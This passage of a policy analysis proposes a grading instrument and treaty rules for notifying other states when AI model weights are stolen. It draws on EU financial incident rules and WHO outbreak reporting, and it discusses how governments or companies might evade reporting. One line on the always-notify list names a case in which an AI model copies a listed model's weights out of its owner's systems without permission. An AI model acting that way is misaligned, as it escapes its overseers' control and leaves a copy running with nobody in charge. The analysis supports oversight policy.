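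Firms also applied the numbers differently. One firm used the classification criteria in its own way for a long time, which raised the total for its whole sector. Some firms entered dates where the form asked how much money they had recovered. The authorities attribute the inconsistencies partly to the system being new, and introduced automated checks in 2026.

The automatic trigger for intrusions does not seem to have overwhelmed regulators with reports. Cybersecurity incidents made up only 10% of the total, and a third of the attacks were attempts to overload a service rather than break into it. This modestly supports an automatic trigger for weight theft, although banks may detect and report intrusions differently from AI companies.

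DORA also counts small incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, occur at least twice within six months and would together meet the test. Most firms must check for such incidents every month. This rule would still miss two thefts of complementary weight files from the same model if the thieves got in by different methods, because the thefts would not share a root cause.

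The EU counts a threat that has not yet caused an incident as significant only if it meets all three conditions: it could affect critical functions or other parties, it is very likely to materialise, and it could meet certain of the main thresholds if it did. Firms report such threats voluntarily, so failing to report one does not breach a reporting duty.

A separate test decides which other EU countries hear about a major incident. A country qualifies if the cause came from there or if the incident had a significant impact there. Its authorities then receive the same details as the original report, with nothing anonymised. A stolen model that hasn't been used would usually fail the impact condition, so states can't simply extend this test to weight theft.

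### An illustrative instrument

The following instrument is an untested example made for this text, and its numbers illustrate how a rule would work. Officials grade each theft on three criteria.

| Grade | Capability | Completeness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below the agreed threshold, or matched by open-weight models in every dangerous skill | Unusable | Nearby intrusion, or less |
| 1 | Over the threshold and ahead of open-weight models in at least one dangerous skill | Repairable | Access |
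| 2 | At the highest agreed danger level, or the developer can't rule that out | Usable | Transfer or outside copy |

They then apply these rules:

- If no grade is 0 and the sum is at least 4, notify.
- If all three grades are 1, send a preliminary notice.
- Otherwise, record the event and set a date to reassess it.

There are 27 possible combinations of grades. Seven lead to a full notice, one to a preliminary notice and 19 to a record.

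The always-notify list covers two cases, in which officials notify without grading anything. The first is when someone finds any weight file from a listed model outside the owner's control. The second is when an AI model moves a listed model's weights out of the owner's systems without permission, because the copy may then be running with nobody in charge of it. A model is listed if it is on the states' public list or has a capability grade of 2 in a government's confidential register.

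Exposed fine-tuning data can raise the completeness grade of stolen weights. If only the data is exposed, the score is 0, or 1 in the rare case where the developer already knows the data can bring an open-weight model up to the capability threshold.

The sum lets high stakes compensate for weaker evidence. Suppose that access to the files means a one-in-three chance of theft, that a full notice does 1 unit of harm if it is a false alarm, and that a preliminary notice does a quarter of that harm and has half the benefit. If a timely full notice would prevent 20 units of harm from the theft of a usable copy of a very dangerous model, it is worth 20/3 − 2/3 = 6 units on average, and a preliminary one is worth about 3.2. If it would prevent only 2 units for a repairable copy of a less dangerous model, it is worth nothing on average (2/3 − 2/3), while a preliminary one is worth about 0.17. With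 these figures, officials should send a full notice on signs of access to the dangerous model and only a preliminary one for the other.

Equal points are a simplification. Going from access to transfer might raise the chance of theft from 33% to 75%, which would slightly more than double the expected saving. A higher capability grade might multiply the expected saving by ten. Different weights could reflect this, but officials would have to learn a more complicated formula based on figures nobody has measured.

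### Eight invented cases

The table compares the instrument with an any-two rule. Under that rule, a grade of 1 or 2 counts as meeting a criterion, and exposed fine-tuning data is the fourth criterion. The three digits are the grades for capability, completeness and evidence.

| Case | Grades | Data exposed? | Instrument | Any-two rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen flagship: a thief copies all files of a model at the highest danger level to a server abroad | 2, 2, 2 | No | Notify | Notify |
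| Old model: a thief publishes all files of a model that open-weight models match | 0, 2, 2 | No | Record | Notify |
| Quiet intruder: someone controls a machine that could open all the flagship's files, but complete logs show that nobody opened any | 2, 2, 0 | No | Record | Notify |
| Opened checkpoint: an intruder opens a model saved at the end of pre-training and slightly ahead of open-weight models; no sign of transfer | 1, 1, 1 | No | Preliminary notice | Notify |
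| Checkpoint and data: a supplier then loses that model's fine-tuning data | 1, 2, 1 | Yes | Notify | Notify |
| Leaked ratings: a broker sells the flagship's preference ratings, but nobody has reached the weights | 2, 0, 2 | Yes | Record | Notify |
| Seized laptop: police find three of the flagship's 200 files | 2, 0, 2 | No | Notify, from the list | Notify |
| Marketing email: an intruder reads email at the flagship's developer and gets no nearer to the weights | 2, 0, 0 | No | Record | Record |

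The two rules disagree about the old model, the quiet intruder, the opened checkpoint and the leaked ratings. In all four cases, only the any-two rule calls for a notice, because it selects every event that the other rule selects and many more. An event can earn a notice by score only if it meets all three graded criteria at least partly, and both entries on the always-notify list require a capable model and evidence of theft, which is enough for the any-two rule. Of the 27 combinations of grades, 20 qualify under the any-two rule when no fine-tuning data is exposed, and 26 when some is.

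Officials using the instrument should record the theft of the old model. Other developers might like to know how the thief got in, but companies can share this without a formal notice between states. The result is sensitive to the capability grade, though. If officials find one dangerous skill in which the old model still leads, its grades become 1, 2 and 2, and they must notify other states.

The quiet intruder is a harder case because the stakes are high. If 3% of nearby intrusions are thefts, a preliminary notice is just about justified before anyone has read the logs, because the threshold can be as low as 2.4%. Complete logs that show no opened files bring the probability of theft close to zero. It is therefore reasonable to only record the intrusion for a day while the company checks, but not for a month. If the logs are missing, officials grade the evidence as access, and the sum of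 5 requires a full notice.

For the opened checkpoint, the any-two rule and the instrument differ only in the kind of notice they require. The any-two rule has no preliminary outcome, so officials would have to send a full notice about a theft that may not have happened. Under the instrument, they would send a short warning instead. If traffic records later show a transfer, the evidence grade rises to 2 and the warning becomes a full notice. Fireworks AI's breach would have produced the same grades by 10 November if the exposed models were slightly ahead of open-weight ones and the incomplete weights were repairable.

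The leaked ratings meet three of the four criteria, but that count overstates how much has happened because the same leak satisfies both the evidence criterion and the data criterion. A developer could do very little with the ratings alone, and a notice would give foreign governments more information about the supplier's security than about any danger to them.

The seized laptop shows why the always-notify list is useful. Three files out of 200 are not enough to run the model, so an official who graded only what the police found would record the case without notifying other states. But whoever had those files could easily have had the rest, and by the time investigators knew whether they did, a warning might be too late.

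### What happens when officials make mistakes

So far, we have assumed that officials grade correctly. To see the effect of errors, suppose that they answer yes or no on each criterion, that each answer is right 80% of the time, and that mistakes are independent. An official then says "yes" with probability 0.8 if the event meets a criterion and 0.2 if it doesn't. The any-two rule leaves out an event only when the official says "yes" to fewer than two criteria.

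For an event that meets all four criteria, the probability of no "yes" answers is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, and the probability of exactly one is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.0256. The rule selects the event in the remaining 97% of cases.

If the event meets two of the four criteria, the official answers "no" to all four with probability 0.2² × 0.8² = 0.0256. The probability of a single "yes" is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.2048 for a criterion the event meets and 0.2² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0128 for one it doesn't. That leaves a 76% chance that the official answers "yes" at least twice and the event is selected.

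An event that meets one criterion gets no "yes" with probability 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1024, only the correct "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.8³ = 0.4096, and only one mistaken "yes" with probability 0.2 × 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.0768. In the remaining 41% of cases it gets at least two, so the any-two rule wrongly selects it.

With three gates, the official has to say "yes" at each one. For an event that meets all three criteria, the probability of three yeses is 0.8³ = 0.512, so officials miss almost half of the events that matter most.

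| Criteria the event really meets | Selected by the any-two rule | Selected by three gates |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 97% | 51% |
| Capability, completeness and evidence | 92% | 51% |
| Two of those three | 76% | 13% |
| One of those three | 41% | 3% |
| None | 18% | 1% |

The any-two rule misses fewer important breaches than gates do, but it produces many more notices. In a hypothetical set of 100 breaches with no exposed fine-tuning data, five meet all three main criteria and warrant a notice, 15 meet two, and 80 meet one. On average, officials using the any-two rule would send about 49 notices and catch 4.6 of the five important breaches, compared with about seven notices and 2.6 important breaches caught using gates.

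### Why precise wording matters most for gates

If clearer questions raised the accuracy of each answer to 95%, gates would catch 4.3 of the five important breaches with about five notices. The any-two rule would catch nearly all five, but officials would still send about 30 notices. Most of the false alarms would occur even if every answer were right, because the rule selects any event that meets two criteria.

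Gates are therefore worth using only if officials can answer the questions reliably. With three gates, officials would have to answer each question correctly about 96.5% of the time to catch 90% of the events that should pass all three.

Wunder and colleagues found far less accuracy on some questions. One was whether an attacker could exploit a flaw over a network or only from the affected computer, which is ambiguous when the victim downloads a malicious file. About 70% of participants chose the official answer for a flaw in Google Chrome, and about 60% did for one in Adobe Acrobat. If all three gates were that hard, officials would select a fully qualifying event only 34% of the time at the Chrome rate, or 22% at the Acrobat rate. But the researchers deliberately chose questions that experts found difficult, so 80% may be a reasonable guess for an average question.

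The same survey suggests that better wording could help. Accuracy depended more on the questions than on how long people had used CVSS or how well they knew the documentation. About 30% of respondents had never read the documentation, so important definitions should be on the form, not in a separate manual.

Practice examples may help too. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight participants each worked through two practice examples, then assessed threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. The severity bands calculated from their answers matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). This is much better than the CVSS results, but the original ratings came from one person, and people can answer individual questions differently and still end up in the same wide severity band.

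The participants also didn't have to calculate the scores. States should design their form the same way, so that officials enter three grades and software shows the outcome. Haustein's respondents often broke even the any-two rule, and a rule that combines a sum and a minimum would probably cause more mistakes.

### How grades and the list limit the damage

Small mistakes matter less with grades than with yes-or-no gates, because a small mistake doesn't always produce a 0. The correct grades for the stolen flagship are all 2. If each grade is right 80% of the time and otherwise one too low, officials would send a full notice in 99.2% of cases and a preliminary one in the other 0.8%.

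That is the favourable case. If half of the mistakes turned a 2 into a 0, each criterion would have a 10% chance of blocking the notice, and officials would send one only 73% of the time (0.9³). The instrument is also less reliable near the boundary. If mistakes in grading the opened checkpoint were equally likely to be one grade too high or too low, officials would send the correct preliminary notice 51% of the time, a full notice 22% and no notice 27%.

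The always-notify list protects against the larger mistakes. Suppose police find the stolen flagship's complete files on the server abroad. Officials must check whether the model is listed and whether the files match the original. If they get each check right 95% of the time, they apply the list correctly in about 90% of cases, close to the best agreement Haustein found among health officials. If they get either check wrong, they still go through the three grades, so the overall chance of a notice is about 97%, compared with 73% using the grades alone.

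The list should stay short, because with each entry, correct answers can no longer prevent an unnecessary notice. An entry such as "any serious intrusion at a leading developer" would also require the judgment that the list is supposed to avoid.

All of these figures depend on mistakes being independent, and some won't be. A company that has lost its server logs may give wrong information about both evidence and completeness. If an official who gets one answer wrong gets all of them wrong, both the any-two rule and the gates select a fully qualifying event 80% of the time, so the any-two rule loses its advantage. A second official can correct some of the independent mistakes. If two people complete the yes-or-no form separately and either can trigger a notice, three gates select a fully qualifying event 76% of the time instead of 51%, but they also select an event that meets only two of the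 gates 24% of the time instead of 13%. The second official helps much less if both rely on the same incomplete report from the company.

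## Could a state or company evade the test, and how would it be checked?

The errors considered so far have been honest mistakes by officials. But a government also has reasons to avoid reporting a theft. It would have to admit that a leading company lost control of something dangerous, and the states it warns might restrict that company's products or look for the same weakness in its security. The company has even more to lose, and it holds nearly all the facts about the theft.

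The party that sees a hazard first has the least reason to report it. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and treat it as an argument for mandatory reporting. But a duty to report only changes behaviour if breaking it carries some risk, and a company may face little risk if its own logs are the only evidence of a theft.

Governments face a similar choice. Suppose that a state that reports a theft loses 1 unit through embarrassment and countermeasures and gains nothing, and that other states would impose a penalty of 5 units if they learned that it had hidden the theft. A selfish government would then hide any theft with less than a 20% chance of being discovered. If outsiders discover only one hidden theft in 20, the penalty has to exceed 20 units before reporting becomes the better choice.

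### Which answers are easiest to shade

Seven combinations of grades require a full notice under the illustrative instrument. In six of them, an official can avoid it by lowering one grade by one point. The exception is the stolen flagship, which has a 2 on every criterion, but even there an official who lowers the evidence grade to 0 only has to record the case.

Capability is probably the easiest grade to understate, because a developer can do it without lying. For example, one kind of AISI test put an open-weight model about four months behind the best closed models, while another put the same model almost seven months behind. If someone steals a five-month-old model, its developer can cite only the four-month result and argue that open models have caught up. Recording test results in a confidential register before any theft makes this harder, but it doesn't stop a developer from testing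 half-heartedly.

The evidence grade depends on how thoroughly the company investigates. Suppose someone logs in from an unfamiliar country at 3 a.m. with an employee's account that can open the weight files. If a manager asks the employee and learns he was asleep at home, the company has found a nearby intrusion. If the file logs are also missing, officials must grade the intrusion as access. If nobody asks him, the company has only a record of an odd login. Wiping the machine that afternoon would be a reasonable security measure, but it would also destroy the evidence.

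A treaty could close part of this gap by treating an alert on such an account as a nearby intrusion unless the company explains it within, say, three days. The rule would be a nuisance for companies that let hundreds of employees open the weights, but this would be useful because it would give them a reason to restrict access.

Completeness is harder to shade, since the default levels apply unless the developer produces test results that justify a lower one.

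A government can also avoid finding out whether a theft must be reported. It can leave its assessment unfinished so that the reporting deadline never starts, or leave the company's report with an intelligence service that never passes it to the responsible office. Only 22 of the 133 National Focal Points that Anema and colleagues surveyed received surveillance data from national security agencies. An office that tracks measles may manage without such data, but one that handles weight thefts would miss much of its evidence.

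### Late and missing notices in the health system

Ebola began spreading in West Africa in 2013, and WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August 2014. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts appointed by WHO, found that some national authorities had at first denied the cases and the extent of the outbreak. The panel called their worry about the economic consequences of openness "understandable".

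More than 40 other countries, nearly a quarter of WHO's members, soon confirmed the worry by imposing travel or trade measures that went beyond WHO's recommendations. These measures violated the Regulations and made it harder for the affected countries to get the staff and supplies they needed. Very few of the countries that imposed them told WHO, and some gave no justification when WHO asked.

WHO shares the blame for the delay. It had called the outbreak unprecedented at a press conference in April 2014, and its experienced staff had sent warnings, but it was reluctant to challenge governments. According to the panel, it was also wary because critics had attacked it for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza, which they considered a false alarm.

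With COVID-19, WHO found public reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. China replied on 3 January, though the Regulations give a state 24 hours to reply. Patel and George, in *Updating the International Health Regulations*, suggest that the rules contributed to late notification, because only states can notify and neither WHO nor outside organisations may help investigate an outbreak without permission.

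A missing notice doesn't prove that a government hid something. In WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, states notified WHO of only seven of 37 events, but some officials may never have heard of the outbreaks. By November 2014, only 64 states had told WHO that they had the surveillance and response capacities the Regulations require. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not reported their status.

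Officials do admit to some reluctance. Anema and colleagues asked them what worried them about communicating early.

| Concern about early communication | With WHO's offices | With neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| It may alarm a neighbouring government unnecessarily | 16% | 31% |
| It may alarm their own government unnecessarily | 25% | 15% |
| It may attract unnecessary media attention | 28% | 25% |
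| It may lead to unnecessary travel or trade restrictions | 18% | 22% |
| None of the listed concerns | 42% | 45% |

These shares are probably too low, because WHO commissioned the survey. Notices about stolen weights would go directly to other governments, some of them rivals, so the right-hand column is the closer comparison, and it is likely optimistic. About 40% of the officials also needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO, and any of them could have the same worries.

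### What the official reviews recommended

The Ebola panel wanted to change what happens to a state after it notifies, and none of its 21 recommendations concerns Annex 2. It suggested insurance to reduce the economic harm from an outbreak, with WHO's risk assessment triggering the payment, and measures to discourage other states from imposing excessive restrictions. It also asked for a level of alert below a full emergency, which would serve a similar purpose to a preliminary notice.

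The panel also wanted a later committee to consider sanctions, citing the World Trade Organization as a precedent. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) objects that most international agreements have no enforcement sanctions and that trade rules mostly don't apply to restrictions on people's movement. More importantly, it argues that the limits on travel bans are part of a bargain in which states and WHO also have duties before and during an outbreak. Once the affected countries and WHO had failed in those duties, other governments would not accept criticism over their own.

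The same thing could happen with a treaty on stolen weights. A state that promises not to punish those who notify it will keep the promise only while it believes it hears about most thefts. If a few concealed thefts came to light, states could stop notifying each other and stop withholding punishment. Heavy penalties would not restore the lost trust, and Washington and Beijing are unlikely to accept penalties from each other anyway.

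After COVID-19, another committee reviewed the Regulations, and WHO's *Report of the Review Committee* (2021) went to the World Health Assembly on 30 April. The committee wanted states to pass laws giving National Focal Points enough seniority and authority, and it wanted WHO to assess how well they perform. An official who needs a minister's permission to report an event may be unable to report it even after applying Annex 2 correctly.

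The wording of Annex 2 gives reluctant governments some room to delay, though. Patel and George describe a WHO consultation, published in 2009, which found that states were unsure whether they needed a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis before notifying. A government that prefers to wait can order another test. The form for weight breaches should therefore state, next to the evidence grades, that officials don't need proof that the weights were copied before they send a preliminary notice.

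### Who else could notice a theft?

WHO may learn of an outbreak even if the government hides it. According to Hamblion, WHO scans about 60,000 pieces of information a month. Under Articles 9 and 10 of the Regulations, it may consider media reports and other unofficial sources, and it must ask the state to verify an event that may be an international emergency. In 2022, 66% of the replies arrived in 24 to 48 hours. If that figure includes faster replies, about a third took more than two days.

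States also have to report on each other. A government that finds an imported case, or contaminated goods from abroad, must tell WHO within 24 hours.

This works because an outbreak leaves sick people, worried doctors and local newspaper stories, whereas a stolen model leaves almost nothing in public view. Gomez and colleagues note that it took intelligence analysis, journalism and independent audits to identify a cluster of Russian influence campaigns, and that data from AI developers would not have revealed the pattern. But those campaigns had to publish their material to have any effect, while a thief can run a stolen model in secret for years.

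Some people outside the government might still notice something.

| Who might notice | What they might see | Why other states may not hear |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and hosting companies | A large, unexplained transfer of files | It may look like ordinary business, and contracts may forbid disclosure |
| Security researchers | An exposed server, or weight files on a criminal forum | They often report only to the company |
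| The company's employees | An internal investigation | They may fear dismissal |
| Criminals seeking a ransom or a buyer | Their own theft | They may lie, and a government that steals weights won't advertise |
| Foreign intelligence services | Messages about the theft, or the copy itself | A warning could reveal how they know |

Intelligence services are the most likely to learn of a theft by another government, but they may also be the least willing to share what they know. Employees may be a better source. OpenAI staff, for example, knew about the 2023 forum hack long before the public did. A protected channel for employees to report to their own government would cost little and would make discovery more likely when a company wants to hide a theft.

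Checking also requires someone to ask whether a theft has occurred. If one state asks another whether it has lost a model's weights, the request reveals what the first state suspects. A state that stole the weights could use such requests to find out whether the victim had noticed. A neutral body could collect tips and send requests without naming the source. It would need rules against speculative requests, such as a minimum amount of evidence before it contacts anyone.

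States could begin with a simpler duty, modelled on the one for imported cases. A government that finds another country's model on a seized machine would have to tell that country, even if it did not know how the files got there.

### Making evasion harder

Officials should record every answer, including those that lead to no notice. Patel and George report that an analysis of 66 statements by WHO's emergency committees found inconsistent reasoning, and that the committees did not regularly state which criteria an event had met. Patel and George propose a scoring instrument for the committee to record the evidence for and against each criterion. A similar form for weight breaches should include the time of each answer, the name of the person who gave it and a list of what the company did not examine. An official can still slant a grade on this form, but has to sign a specific claim that somebody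 may check later.

The form is useful because an auditor can review it later. If a government assesses about 20 breaches a year and officials deliberately misgrade one, an auditor who samples five has only a one-in-four chance of picking it. With so few cases, the auditor can read them all. Waiting a year before the audit would make the files less sensitive, because open-weight models will often have caught up with the models involved by then. The auditor would probably have to come from the same country, and other states would receive only the number of breaches assessed, the outcomes and the number of decisions the auditor thought wrong.

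The audit should start from the companies' security alerts and work towards the government's files, because the auditor can't review a breach that nobody recorded. If the government was never told about an alert concerning an account that could open a leading model's weights, the auditor should ask why.

Early notices that prove wrong also need protection, as WHO's experience after H1N1 suggests. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses under a no-blame principle. A company that reports in good faith should not be fined because the alarm was false. The protection shouldn't extend to a company that reported late, or to negligence that a regulator can prove from other evidence. The protection would be weaker between states, since 40 governments ignored a comparable commitment during the Ebola outbreak. Leaving the company's name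 out of a preliminary notice is more dependable than a promise not to use the notice against the company.

If domestic law required companies, including those that only store weights, to report thefts to their government, evasion would become more awkward for the government too, because it could no longer claim ignorance once it had a dated report on file.

Independent assessors could do the most to expose companies that choose not to look for thefts, provided the assessors can read the logs themselves. The Ebola panel considered it unacceptable that states alone rated their health capacities, and called for peer review or another external check. AI companies would reasonably object that each assessor is another person who could leak their secrets or be bribed. Foreign assessors would be even harder to accept. Domestic assessors with security clearance, whom the government pays and rotates,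 are a plausible compromise, although they would not catch a government and a company that agreed to conceal a theft.

Assessors shouldn't rely only on written procedures. Patel and George note that even countries that technically met the Regulations' standards struggled with COVID-19. Assessors would learn more from an unannounced drill in which one of them plants a harmless decoy among the weight files, copies it out with a borrowed password and times how long a draft notice takes to reach the responsible ministry.

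### A trial before adoption

Before committing themselves, states could test the instrument on invented breaches, as Haustein and colleagues did with invented health events. Their ten events were too few for precise results, so a trial of 24 breaches would be better, with about half of them close to the line between a notice and a record.

Eight states could each provide two teams of three officials, with the teams working separately. If two teams from the same country disagree as often as teams from different countries, the questions are probably at fault. If they agree with each other but not with foreign teams, the cause is more likely to be national training or interests.

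The organisers should release the facts in stages, because officials in a real case don't get a complete file on the first day. On day 1 a team might learn of a suspicious login, on day 5 that the company has no file logs for that night, and on day 30 that a large transfer went to a server abroad. Gomez and colleagues similarly asked what evidence was available at different times. The organisers could also tell half of the teams that the victim company is from their own country and the other half that it is foreign. If officials grade the same evidence lower for their own companies, the wording lets national interest influence the grade too much.

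Seven experts would decide which breaches other states should be told about, without seeing the instrument's questions. As in the health study, an answer given by at least five of them would become the standard. Cases where fewer than five agree could still be used to measure agreement between teams, but not accuracy.

The organisers should publish their targets before the first team sees a case. A reasonable target is for two randomly chosen teams to agree in 80% of cases on whether to send any notice. For a single yes-or-no question, about 89% of teams must give the same answer to reach that level (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). Health officials did about that well on polio, which was on a list, and much worse on most other events.

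Disagreement on the hard cases matters more, so those cases need their own target, perhaps 70% agreement between pairs of teams. If the teams were unanimous on the 12 easy cases, agreement between pairs would average 80% across all 24 even if only 72% of teams gave the majority answer on each of the 12 hard ones. Teams can also agree on a wrong answer, so they should select at least nine in ten of the breaches that the panel wants reported.

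If teams often differ on one criterion, the organisers should rewrite it and test it again with new breaches and new teams, since the old teams will have learned the answers. If a criterion fails twice, they should drop it or replace it with a short list of events that officials can look up. They can use the cases on which teams differed as worked examples in the guidance.

After the main trial, each team could revisit the breaches it reported and look for a way to avoid giving notice without writing anything false. This would reveal loopholes that honest use does not. Publishing them might help evaders. Gomez and colleagues considered the same risk for their own analysis and judged it low because the weaknesses they found are visible in public legal texts. A treaty's loopholes would also be visible in its public text.

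A trial of this kind could not show whether governments will be honest, because the teams would have no company to protect, no minister to persuade and no rival waiting for the message. The organisers would also give them the facts, whereas in a real breach the main danger may be that the company never looks for them. The trial could not predict the share of unnecessary notices either, because its cases would warrant a notice far more often than those in an ordinary year. Its accuracy figures would also depend on the panel's guesses.
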